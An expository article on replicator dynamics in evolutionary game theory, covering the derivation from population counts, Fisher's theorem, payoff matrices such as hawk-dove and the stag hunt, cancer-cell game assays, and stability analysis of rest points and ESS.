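# Replicator Dynamics: From Population Shares to Absolute Populations

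## What the replicator equation says

The replicator equation is a differential equation that gives the rate at which each type's share of a population rises or falls. The types might be strains of a microbe or traders who follow different rules. A type's share grows when the type does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse. Biologists use the equation to model natural selection, game theorists to model the spread of strategies, and economists to model the movement of workers between regions and of capital between investors.

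### From counts to shares

Let N_i be the count of type i, meaning the number of its individuals, and let N be the total over all types. The share of type i is x_i = N_i / N, which much of the literature calls its frequency. Suppose that each count grows in proportion to itself:

dN_i/dt = g_i N_i

The factor g_i is the type's fitness: births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. Adding up the types gives the growth of the total,

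dN/dt = Σ g_j N_j = N Σ x_j g_j = N ḡ

where ḡ = Σ x_j g_j is the mean fitness, the average of the types' fitness weighted by their shares. Now apply the quotient rule to x_i = N_i / N:

dx_i/dt = (dN_i/dt) / N − N_i (dN/dt) / N² = g_i x_i − x_i ḡ = x_i (g_i − ḡ)

The last expression is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker (1978) derived it this way in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* and kept the equation for N alongside it. Together, the two equations contain the same information as the original counts.

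Nothing in these steps restricts g_i, so it may be constant or vary with the shares, the counts or the weather. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives the equation for fitness that depends in any continuous way on all the counts. It adds that almost any model of positive counts fits the form, because if a count changes at the rate F_i, we can set g_i = F_i / N_i. The equation alone therefore gives very little information about any particular population, and a modeller makes a claim about the world only by stating what each g_i depends on. If g_i depends on the counts, the share equation may be impossible to solve without the equation for N.

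Baez's substitution fails at N_i = 0, where the usual form does assume that an absent type stays absent, because each type produces only its own kind. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, therefore treats mutation and recombination as outside the equation's scope. The substitution could include mutation while every count is positive, but "fitness" would then no longer measure how well a type reproduces.

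### A worked example with constant fitness

Type A starts with 100 individuals and grows at 5% a day, while type B starts with 900 and grows at 3% a day. A's share is 0.1, so mean fitness is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.032 per day. A's share rises at first by 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.032) = 0.0018 per day, or 0.18 percentage points.

The whole path is easier to follow through the odds of A, the ratio N_A / N_B. Each count grows exponentially, so

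N_A / N_B = (100 e^(0.05t)) / (900 e^(0.03t)) = (1/9) e^(0.02t)

Only the difference between the two rates is left. A makes up half the population when e^(0.02t) = 9, which happens after ln 9 / 0.02 ≈ 110 days, when each type has 24,300 members. A needs another 110 days to go from half to nine tenths. Its share never reaches 1, because B keeps growing too. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, prove that for any number of types with constant fitness, the ratio of each other type to the fittest one decays exponentially, and the fittest type's share approaches 1.

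The 5% is a continuous rate, which is easy to confuse with growth in daily steps. If the types instead multiply once a day, by 1.05 and 1.03, the odds grow by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each day and A needs 114 days to reach half. Taylor and Jonker also give the equation for such separate generations, and show that a mix that is stable in continuous time may be unstable in steps, because the steps overshoot.

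### Adding the same term to every type

Suppose that something raises or lowers every type's fitness by the same amount c. Mean fitness moves by c as well, so g_i − ḡ does not change and neither do the shares. The amount c may itself vary with time, with the shares or with the total. The counts, however, can change enormously. Here are three versions of the example, all at the moment when A reaches one half, just short of day 110:

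| Fitness of A and B, per day | Share of A | Total population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.03 | one half | 48,600 |
| −0.01 and −0.03 | one half | 67 |
| 0.05 − 0.00001 N and 0.03 − 0.00001 N | one half | about 3,560 |

In the second row, A's share rises while its count falls from 100 to 33. A rising share is not evidence that a type is growing in number, and someone who records only shares cannot tell the three populations apart.

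Economic models use the same property. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market of disciplined and impulsive traders and finds that a trading cost that burdens both types equally has no effect on the long-run mix. The term must be equal per head. Removing ten individuals of each type every day does not meet this condition, because on the first day it takes 10% of A and about 1% of B.

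### Mean fitness and the variance of fitness

While each g_i is constant, mean fitness changes only because the shares change:

dḡ/dt = Σ g_i dx_i/dt = Σ g_i x_i (g_i − ḡ) = Σ x_i (g_i − ḡ)²

The last step works because the deviations x_i (g_i − ḡ) add up to zero, so subtracting ḡ times their sum changes nothing. The result is the variance of fitness across the population, which cannot be negative. Mean fitness therefore never falls, and it rises as long as types of different fitness remain. In the example, the variance starts at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.000036, so mean fitness at first rises from 0.032 at 0.000036 per day. The rate peaks at 0.0001 per day when the types are equally common, then falls toward zero as mean fitness approaches 0.05.

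In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher presented a law of this kind as the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which led to a long dispute because the law is false in general. If fitness itself changes, dḡ/dt has a second term, Σ x_i dg_i/dt. In the crowded population in the third row of the table, the variance is still 0.0001 per day when A reaches half, but population growth is lowering everyone's fitness by about 0.00016 per day, so mean fitness is falling. It has dropped from 0.022 to about 0.004, even though the fitter type's share has grown throughout.

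George Price, and later Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards, argued that Fisher had meant only the first part. Ewens thought that the theorem, read in this way, had much less biological substance than Fisher claimed for it. Baez offers a version that holds for any growth rates:

Σ (dx_i/dt)² / x_i = variance of fitness

The left side is the squared speed at which the shares change, with a given change counting more for a rare type than for a common one. On day 0 of the example it is 0.0018²/0.1 + 0.0018²/0.9 = 0.000036, which equals the variance of fitness. So the variance always measures how fast the mix is changing, but it measures how fast mean fitness rises only in special cases, such as constant fitness.

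### Fitness that changes with shares or with numbers

Fitness is *frequency-dependent* when it changes with the shares of the types. An aggressive animal, for example, gains more where most of its rivals retreat than where most of them fight back. Modellers usually express frequency dependence with a payoff matrix, a table of what each type gains from meeting each type. Fitness is *density-dependent* when it changes with the counts even if the shares stay the same, as it does for cells that run short of food as they multiply.

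Some biologists confuse a type's share of the population with its absolute numbers, partly because "common" can refer to either. The geneticist Richard Lewontin suggested that selection in favour of rare types should be widespread, since a genotype that is its own worst enemy loses fitness as it becomes more common. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* argues that this describes absolute numbers. A genotype that is alone in its habitat always has a 100% share, yet its growth slows as the habitat fills. The crowding also harms a rare variant there, so its rarity may bring no advantage.

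Both effects can act at once. *Negative frequency-dependent selection is intensified at higher population densities in protist populations* reports experiments in which strains of the single-celled *Oxyrrhis marina* competed from starting shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at three densities. Selection depended strongly on the shares at 5,000 cells per millilitre, weakly at 500, and not detectably at 2,000. An experiment run only at 2,000 cells per millilitre would have missed this dependence.

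### Where the equation and its name come from

Population geneticists have known a special case, for competing variants of one gene, since the 1930s. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied equations of the same type for self-copying RNA and DNA molecules in a reactor. An outflow dilutes the mixture just fast enough to hold the total concentration constant, so the dilution rate must equal the average rate of copying, and it is the physical counterpart of mean fitness.

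Taylor and Jonker brought the equation to animal behaviour. John Maynard Smith and Price had already defined an evolutionarily stable state, roughly a mix of strategies in which any small deviant group does worse than the rest. Their definition didn't describe how the mix changes over time, and Taylor and Jonker supplied an equation for this. Peter Schuster and Sigmund gave the equation its name in a 1983 paper. They took it from "replicator", Richard Dawkins's word for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and comes in variants that affect how many copies there are. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit the equation to the 1978 paper and its name to the 1983 one, while noting the earlier appearances. Bratus and colleagues give priority within evolutionary theory to Eigen and Schuster and, independently, to a group that included V. A. Ratner and Yu. M.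 Svirezhev.

### Reproduction, imitation and movement

In the interpretation closest to the derivation, individuals reproduce. Taylor and Jonker assume that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it to its offspring, so fitness is births minus deaths. Sigmund concedes that assuming asexual reproduction seems unnatural for animals, but reports that in many important examples, models with sexual reproduction have the same main features.

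The second reading needs no births. People occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random and, if the other person has the higher payoff, copy that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to the gap. Write a_i for the payoff of behaviour i, ā for the average payoff and k for the constant of proportionality. Between behaviours i and j the net flow towards i is k x_i x_j (a_i − a_j), and summing over j gives

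dx_i/dt = k x_i (a_i − ā)

This is the replicator equation again, with k setting the speed. The number of people stays fixed, however, so dN/dt = N ḡ does not apply, and a high average payoff does not make the population grow. The result also depends on the copying rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if people copy anyone who does better, however small the gap, a behaviour spreads when its payoff exceeds the population's median payoff, rather than the mean as in the replicator equation.

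The third reading is movement, which covers two different cases. When money moves, capital replaces headcount, as in Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2002). Zhang likewise lets the capital of each trader type grow at its own rate, so the derivation from counts applies unchanged and ḡ is the growth rate of all the capital in the market.

In models of migration, x_i is the share of workers who live in region i, and fitness is the real wage or standard of living there. Ikeda, Kogure and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Hierarchical Spatial Economy* to model Britain, France and Germany, divided into 109 regions. They also show that when regions are grouped into countries, each country's share follows the same equation, with the average utility of its residents as its fitness. The same algebra works for any grouping of types.

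Economists mostly postulate this migration rule rather than derive it from individual decisions. *Continuous space core-periphery model with transport costs in differentiated agriculture* (2022) openly adopts it as an "ad-hoc" dynamic. *Modelling Migration and Economic Agglomeration with Active Brownian Particles* argues that, in Paul Krugman's well-known regional model, the rule implies that workers always know the average wage of the whole economy and leave at once when their own falls below it, whatever the distance and with no doubt of finding a new job. *Pattern formation by advection-diffusion in new economic geography* (2024) objects that people often move only to nearby places and for reasons unrelated to wages, and it supports a different equation, in which the population drifts and spreads through space.

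## Writing fitness that depends on shares

To make fitness depend on shares, a modeller has to state who meets whom and what each type gains from each kind of meeting. The simplest assumption is that individuals meet in pairs, at random, in a very large population. Every individual then has a proportion x_j of its meetings with type j. If type i gains a_ij from each of those, its average payoff is

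f_i = Σ a_ij x_j

where the sum runs over all types j. The numbers a_ij form the payoff matrix. Row i holds the payoffs to type i, and column j holds the payoffs to everyone who meets type j.

A payoff may be food or money, so the modeller has to convert it into a growth rate. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, write fitness as 1 + w f_i, where 1 is the background fitness, which doesn't depend on the game, and w measures how strongly the game affects reproduction. If the background is the same for every type, it cancels in the replicator equation and w changes only the speed, so we can set fitness equal to payoff by rescaling time. In a small population, payoffs calculated from shares are slightly off, because individuals don't meet themselves. With five A's among ten individuals, an A meets another A in 4 of 9 encounters rather than half.

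Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that adding a constant c to every entry in column j of the matrix leaves the share dynamics unchanged. Everyone who meets type j then gains an extra c, so every type's fitness rises by the same amount, c x_j.

### Hawks and doves

Two animals contest a prize worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by 6. A dove makes threats but retreats from a hawk. Two hawks each win half the time, and two doves share the prize.

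| Payoff to | from meeting a hawk | from meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (4 − 6)/2 = −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

If h is the share of hawks, a hawk earns −h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 5h on average and a dove earns 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. The replicator equation becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 3h)

At 10% hawks, a hawk earns 3.5 and a dove 1.8, so hawks spread. At 90%, a hawk earns −0.5 and a dove 0.2, so hawks decline. From either starting point, the population settles at two thirds hawks, where both types earn 2/3. In general, the share of hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, provided the loss is larger. If the loss were only 3, a hawk among hawks would earn 0.5 and a dove among hawks would earn 0, so hawks would take over completely.

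*Modelling the dynamics of traits involved in fighting-predators–prey system* derives the mean payoff in this game as half the prize minus h² times half the cost, which here is 2 − 3h². In a population of only doves, each therefore earns 2, three times the mean payoff in the mixture that the population eventually reaches. The population can't remain all doves, because the first hawk to arrive earns 4.

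### Every pairwise game between two types

The same calculation works for any two types. With x the share of type 1,

f_1 − f_2 = (a_11 − a_21) x − (a_22 − a_12)(1 − x)

Only two differences matter. The first, a_11 − a_21, is the advantage of type 1 over a rare newcomer of type 2 when nearly everyone is type 1. The second, a_22 − a_12, is the corresponding advantage of type 2 when nearly everyone is type 2. Their signs settle the outcome:

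| a_11 − a_21 | a_22 − a_12 | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | type 1 takes over | hawks, when injury costs 3 |
| negative | positive | type 2 takes over | defectors in the prisoner's dilemma |
| negative | negative | both coexist | hawks and doves, when injury costs 6 |
| positive | positive | the start decides | the stag hunt |

If one difference is zero, the other decides, and if both are zero the shares never move. In the last two rows of the table there is a mixture at which the types do equally well:

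x* = (a_22 − a_12) / [(a_11 − a_21) + (a_22 − a_12)]

For hawks and doves the differences are −1 and −2, so x* = 2/3 again. When both differences are positive, x* is a threshold that the shares move away from. In the stag hunt, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. The differences are 1 and 3, so stag hunters spread only if they start above 75%. A population that starts with 60% stag hunters ends up all hunting hares and earning 3 each, although everyone would earn 4 if all hunted stags.

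### Selection that lowers mean fitness

With constant fitness, mean fitness never falls. With payoffs that depend on shares, it can fall the whole way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is always more. Mean fitness is

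x · 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

This expression increases with x from 0 to 1. Since the share of cooperators always falls, mean fitness always falls too, from 3 when everyone cooperates towards 1 when nobody does. If cooperators start at 99% of the population, their share falls to 50% after 2.5 units of time and to 10% after 4.2, while mean fitness falls from 2.99 to 2.25 and then to 1.29.

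At the halfway point the variance of fitness is 0.56, so mean fitness would rise at 0.56 per unit of time if each type's fitness stayed fixed. But both types' fitness falls as cooperators become rarer, which lowers the mean at 1.31 per unit of time, so mean fitness falls at a net rate of 0.75.

Whether the population shrinks depends on factors the payoffs leave out, such as deaths. Suppose that both types also die at a rate of 2 per unit of time. The shares follow the same path, but a population of only cooperators grows at a rate of 1, and a population of only defectors shrinks at that rate. The total population starts to fall once cooperators make up less than 38% of it, and then heads for extinction while defectors, who have the higher fitness, keep gaining share.

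Under frequency dependence, the mean payoff can rise as well as fall. In a population that starts with 90% hawks, it rises from −0.43 to 0.67 as doves recover.

### Groups of more than two

Many interactions involve several individuals at once, and then a table of pairwise payoffs is not enough. Let groups of n form at random from two types. The number k of type 1 among an individual's n − 1 companions follows the binomial distribution, so

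f_i = Σ C(n−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k) P_i(k)

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k companions out of n − 1, and P_i(k) is the payoff to type i with k companions of type 1. For pairs this gives back the straight lines of the previous examples. For larger groups it generally gives a curve.

*Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* works out such formulas for hawks and doves. One hawk wins the prize, every other hawk in the group pays the cost of injury, and doves share the prize only if no hawk is present. With the same prize of 4 and cost of 6, hawks settle at these shares:

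| Group size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 66.7% | 40.9% | 23.6% | 11.5% |

In groups of three, the hawks' advantage is (8 − 22h + 6h²)/3, compared with 2 − 3h in pairs. A modeller who used the pairwise matrix for contests among ten animals would overestimate the number of hawks almost sixfold.

Fitness can remain linear in the shares even in larger groups. In *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018) classify group games by whether the growth in output speeds up, stays steady, slows down, or happens in one jump at a threshold as cooperators are added. In the steady case, each cooperator gives up K to produce V, which the whole group of n shares equally. Switching from defection to cooperation changes an individual's payoff by V/n − K, whatever the others do. The difference in fitness is therefore the same at every mixture, and the shares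 change as they would if both fitnesses were constant.

A threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose that in groups of five, everyone receives 4 if at least three members cooperate, and that cooperating costs 1. A cooperator makes a difference only when exactly two of the four companions cooperate, so the cooperators' advantage is

4 × 6x²(1 − x)² − 1

This is negative when cooperators are rare, positive at intermediate shares, and negative again when they are common, crossing zero at 28.6% and 71.4%. Below 28.6% cooperation dies out, and above it the population settles at 71.4% cooperators. No pairwise game between two types can have both a threshold and a stable mixture, because the fitness difference is then a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. *Evolving synergetic interactions* shows more generally that a pairwise game has at most one isolated rest point with all types present,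 while a game among m players with n types can have up to (m − 1)^(n−1).

*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third type, the protector, which bears an extra cost for protection against a shared disaster. The protection works only if enough group members take part. A protector's advantage over an ordinary cooperator is the probability that it completes the quorum times the loss this avoids, minus the extra cost. If the quorum is at least two, a lone protector among defectors achieves nothing, so making the protection more effective does not help the first few protectors to spread. More effective protection can still create a stable mixture of protectors and defectors, but the population reaches it only if it starts with enough protectors. For some parameter values, full cooperation, full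 defection and this mixture are all stable.

Group size may vary. Broom and colleagues find that more variable group sizes favour cooperation in public goods games without a threshold, but the effect is less consistent in games with one.

### Separating intrinsic growth from interactions

A payoff matrix combines how fast each type grows alone with how the types affect each other. Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*, separate the two for a wild type and a mutant. The diagonal entries are the intrinsic growth rates, which an experimenter can measure by growing each type alone. The difference between the two entries in a row is the effect of the other type. If this difference is zero in both rows, fitness doesn't depend on the shares.

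Let s be the mutant's intrinsic advantage, u the change in the mutant's growth when it is surrounded by wild type, and v the change in the wild type's growth when it is surrounded by mutants. If x is the share of mutants,

f_mutant − f_wild = s + u(1 − x) − v x

A rare mutant spreads if s + u is positive, and a mutant that has nearly taken over finishes doing so if s − v is positive. The paper swaps the signs of these boundaries more than once and names the wrong winner in both outcomes where one type takes over, so its replicator equation is the better source for the signs.

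One of the matrices that Barker-Clarke and colleagues collected is for lung cancer cells, some sensitive to a drug and some resistant, grown without the drug but with fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell. Sensitive cells grew at 2.6 alone and at 3.5 among resistant cells. Resistant cells grew at 3.0 alone and at 3.1 among sensitive cells. So s = 0.4, u = 0.1 and v = 0.9, and the resistant cells' advantage is 0.5 − x. Resistant cells grow faster alone than sensitive cells do, but in the model they stop spreading when they reach half the population, because sensitive cells benefit so much from their presence.

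Interactions can also hide themselves completely. Suppose that the wild type grows at 1 when alone. Barker-Clarke and colleagues name three cases in which a mixture behaves at every share as if there were no interactions, but with the wrong intrinsic difference:

| Case | Mutant's advantage alone | Mutant's advantage in any mixture | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
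| Mirroring | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mimicry | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

These values are for the continuous replicator equation, in which the difference between fitnesses determines how fast shares change. The paper uses the ratio of fitnesses, which suits generations that don't overlap, and exact mirroring then requires v = 0.22.

Masking can't be detected from shares because adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix doesn't change the share dynamics. In the masked population, both types earn 1 from meeting a wild type and 1.1 from meeting a mutant. Subtracting 0.1 from the second column makes every entry 1, which is the matrix for two identical types, so the two populations have the same share dynamics. More generally, share data determine only s + u and s − v, which is not enough to find the three unknowns s, u and v. An experimenter has to measure growth rates to separate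 them.

It is hard to judge from the data so far how common the extreme cases are. The collection contains 29 matrices from eight publications. Some are dominated by intrinsic differences and some by interactions, but according to the paper, researchers are probably more likely to publish results in which interactions appear. Ten of the matrices come from a single study of tumours in mice, and they are close to mirroring because the study's method sets one entry to zero. When the counts vary as well, unequal intrinsic growth causes further difficulties, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) discuss in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*.

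### Measuring fitness at one mixture only

The lung cancer matrix shows how misleading a single mixture can be:

| Share of resistant cells | Growth of sensitive cells | Growth of resistant cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.69 | 3.09 |
| 50% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 90% | 3.41 | 3.01 |

Resistance would appear to win in an experiment with the resistant type at 10%, make no difference at 50%, and lose at 90%. Growing each type alone, and also both together in one mixture, is better. These measurements are enough to fill in the whole payoff matrix, but only if fitness is linear in the shares, and they cannot be used to test whether it is.

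Researchers who study cancer cells now use a more demanding design, the game assay. They label two cell lines with different fluorescent colours, mix them in several proportions, and plot the growth of each against the shares. *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance*, for instance, reports growth at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% resistant cells with no drug, with each of two drugs alone, and with both together. The ends of the plotted lines give the four matrix entries. Researchers always have to extrapolate two of these, because they cannot directly measure the growth of a type whose share is practically zero.

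In *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026) revisited the lung cancer experiments, which had used eight starting mixtures. They object that the four matrix entries absorb everything else that affects growth, including crowding. When they fitted a model with explicit crowding, fibroblasts again promoted coexistence and the drug again led to the loss of one cell type. The matrix therefore predicted the outcome reasonably well here, but a matrix measured at one density may not hold at another.

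### Assuming random meetings

The formula f_i = Σ a_ij x_j is wrong if individuals meet their own type more often than its share implies, as they do when offspring stay near their parents. Suppose that an individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. Each entry a_ij then becomes r a_ii + (1 − r) a_ij. In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of cooperators changes from −(1 + x) to

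2r − (1 − r)(1 + x)

Defectors still take over if r is below one third, and cooperators take over if it is above one half. In between, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators. Changing r changes only the pattern of meetings, not the payoffs from each meeting.

Nowak and colleagues model populations in which each individual interacts only with its k neighbours. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the place. If the game affects reproduction only weakly and mutation is rare, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma are more common than defectors in the long run when 3σ + 0 > 5 + σ, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). With these payoffs, that holds only for k = 2, when the individuals form a ring. With three neighbours, σ is 2 and defectors are more common.

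Clustering also affects measured matrices. If cells in a dish grow in patches, a game assay measures the combined effect of the patches and the individual contacts. The resulting matrix may predict that dish well but fail for the same cells in a stirred flask or a tumour, where they meet in different proportions.

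## Finding rest points and testing whether they are stable

With two types, the signs of two payoff differences determine the outcome, but with three or more, a modeller has to find every rest point (a mix at which the shares stop changing) and test whether it is stable. For example, suppose bullies join the hawks and doves. A bully attacks, but runs away if its opponent fights back. When two bullies meet, each is equally likely to run first. The prize is still worth 4, and an injury still reduces the payoff by 6.

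| Payoff to | from meeting a hawk | from meeting a dove | from meeting a bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bully | 0 | 4 | 2 |

### Solve, invade, disturb

At a rest point, all the types present earn the same payoff, because a share x_i stays constant only if it is zero or type i earns exactly the average. To find the rest points, we take each possible set of types, set their payoffs equal, require their shares to add up to 1, and solve. With n types there are 2^n − 1 such sets. The equations are linear, so each set usually has one solution or none, and a solution counts only if all its shares are positive.

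Here there are seven sets of types to check. Each type on its own is a rest point. Hawks and doves balance at two thirds hawks, as before. Hawks and bullies have the same payoffs among themselves as hawks and doves do, so they also balance at two thirds hawks. A bully earns more than a dove whenever either type is present, so doves and bullies cannot balance, with or without hawks.

The next step is to calculate what each absent type would earn if a few of its members arrived. Rare newcomers meet only residents, so the growth rate of their share is their payoff against the residents minus the residents' average payoff. If this is positive for any absent type, the rest point is unstable.

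| Rest point | Average payoff | Growth rate of rare newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| All hawks | −1 | doves 1, bullies 1 |
| All doves | 2 | hawks 2, bullies 2 |
| All bullies | 2 | hawks 2, doves −2 |
| 2/3 hawks, 1/3 doves | 2/3 | bullies 2/3 |
| 2/3 hawks, 1/3 bullies | 2/3 | doves −2/3 |

Only the mix of hawks and bullies is stable. The mix of hawks and doves is stable when those are the only types, but not once bullies can enter the population. Stability depends on which types the model includes.

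The last step is to check that the types present return to their balance after a small disturbance. Hawks and bullies alone follow the same equation as hawks and doves, dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 3h). The right-hand side has slope −2/3 at h = 2/3, so a small deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t/3) and the mix is stable.

Hofbauer and Sigmund state that if no rest point includes all the types, every path approaches the boundary of the set of possible mixes, where at least one share is zero.

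### Eigenvalues as rates

Close to a rest point, the replicator equation is almost linear, so each share changes at a rate that is approximately a weighted sum of the shares' small deviations from the rest point. The weights are the partial derivatives of dx_i/dt with respect to the shares, and they form the Jacobian matrix. A small disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^(λt), so the eigenvalues determine how quickly disturbances grow or fade.

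Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, a ± ib. The shares then oscillate around the rest point with period 2π/b and amplitude proportional to e^(at). A rest point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive one. If the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the rest point is stable.

Since the shares add up to 1, a rest point in a model with n types has n − 1 eigenvalues. The growth rate of each absent type is one of them, so the invasion check has already found those. A program that treats all n shares as independent returns an extra eigenvalue, equal to minus the mean fitness, which describes a change in the sum of the shares. Because that sum is fixed, the extra eigenvalue has no bearing on stability, but it can mislead. For example, subtracting 1 from every payoff in the hawk–bully table leaves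 the behavior of the shares unchanged but makes mean fitness at the stable mix −1/3. The program then returns an eigenvalue of +1/3, which wrongly suggests that the mix is unstable.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no type, present or absent, would earn more than the population average, which is the same as passing the invasion check with ties allowed. Every game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Sigmund (2011) proves this in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* by adding a small amount of immigration of every type. The immigration pushes the shares away from zero, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a rest point with all types present. As the immigration shrinks to zero, this rest point approaches a Nash equilibrium.

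An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that, once everyone uses it, no small group with a different strategy can invade. Strategies may be mixed, which means that an individual chooses among behaviours with fixed probabilities. Write E(q, p) for the average payoff of strategy q against strategy p. Then p is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy q:

- equilibrium: E(q, p) ≤ E(p, p)
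- stability: if E(q, p) = E(p, p), then E(q, q) < E(p, q)

The equilibrium condition makes p a Nash equilibrium. The stability condition applies when newcomers and residents do equally well against residents, so the outcome depends on how each does against newcomers. If we read the probabilities in p as shares of a population, p is an evolutionarily stable state.

The stability condition matters if we replace the bullies with "owners". An owner fights like a hawk if it reached the prize first, which happens in half of its contests, and like a dove otherwise. Against the mix of hawks and doves it earns 2/3, the same as hawks and doves do, so the mix is a Nash equilibrium and the owners' growth rate as newcomers is zero. But the mix is not an ESS, because two owners never injure each other and earn 2 on average, while the mix earns only 4/3 against owners. An owner's payoff exceeds the average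 of a hawk's and a dove's by three quarters of the owners' share, so owners spread very slowly while they are rare and eventually take over.

A *strict* Nash equilibrium is one in which every alternative earns less, without ties. The concepts are linked in one direction:

strict Nash equilibrium → ESS → stable rest point → Nash equilibrium → rest point

No arrow can be reversed:

| A population can be at | without being at | Example |
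|---|---|---|
| a rest point | a Nash equilibrium | all doves |
| a Nash equilibrium | a stable rest point | the hawk–dove mix, if owners can arrive |
| a stable rest point | an ESS | the uneven rock–paper–scissors game below |
| an ESS | a strict Nash equilibrium | the hawk–dove mix, if there are no other types |

With only two types, a stable rest point is always an ESS, as *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics* (2022) points out.

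### Why an interior ESS attracts every path

Eigenvalues describe only small disturbances. If an ESS p is interior, meaning that it includes every type, a stronger result holds: every path that starts with all types present ends at p. The proof uses the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the shares x from p:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / x_i)

D is zero when x = p and positive everywhere else, and it becomes infinite if any share falls to zero. It works as a distance from p, and the proof shows that selection always reduces it.

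1. Since p is a Nash equilibrium that includes every type, all types earn the same against it. Any other mix x therefore ties with p against p, and the stability condition gives E(p, x) > E(x, x).
2. Along a path, the replicator equation gives (dx_i/dt) / x_i = f_i − f̄, where f̄ = E(x, x) is the mean payoff. Hence dD/dt = −Σ p_i (f_i − f̄) = −[E(p, x) − E(x, x)], which is negative unless x = p.
3. D is finite at the start and never rises, so no share can approach zero. Nor can D level off at some positive value d. Among the states where D lies between d and its starting value, the speed at which it falls has a positive minimum, so D would drop below d after a finite time. D therefore falls to zero and x approaches p.

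*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) proves the converse, that an interior state is an ESS if relative entropy falls along every nearby path. It also compares the process with Bayesian learning, in which relative entropy measures the information gained.

### Rock–paper–scissors

In this game, each type beats one of the other two and loses to the other. The winner of a meeting gains w, the loser loses l, and two of the same type get nothing.

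| Payoff to | from meeting rock | from meeting paper | from meeting scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

A population of a single type is a rest point, but it is unstable because the type that beats it grows at rate w when rare. A mix of only two types is not a rest point, because one beats the other. The only remaining rest point is the centre, with one third of each type, where every type earns (w − l)/3.

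To find the eigenvalues, let u_R, u_P and u_S be small deviations of the three shares from 1/3. Near the centre, mean fitness changes only with the squares of the deviations, so we can treat it as constant. Then du_R/dt = (w u_S − l u_P)/3, and similarly for paper. Substituting u_S = −u_R − u_P gives

du_R/dt = −(w/3) u_R − ((w + l)/3) u_P

du_P/dt = ((w + l)/3) u_R + (l/3) u_P

The eigenvalues of this system solve λ² + ((w − l)/3) λ + (w² + wl + l²)/9 = 0, so

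λ = −(w − l)/6 ± i√3(w + l)/6

For w = 2 and l = 1, the eigenvalues are −1/6 ± 0.87i. The shares circle the centre once every 7.3 units of time, and each turn reduces the deviation to about 30% of its previous size.

Relative entropy extends this to the whole space. For the centre it gives

dD/dt = −((w − l)/6) [(x_R − x_P)² + (x_P − x_S)² + (x_S − x_R)²]

Suppose a population starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, with w = 2 and l = 1. Paper earns 0.8 while rock and scissors each earn 0.1, so paper spreads first. D starts at 0.070 and falls at 0.023 per unit of time, or a third of its value. This relative rate is twice the 1/6 from the eigenvalues because D is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation.

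If wins are larger than losses, every path that starts with all three types spirals in to the centre. If they are equal, the eigenvalues have zero real part and don't show whether the centre is stable, but D is constant, so each path follows its own closed loop. If losses are larger, D rises and the paths spiral out towards the edges.

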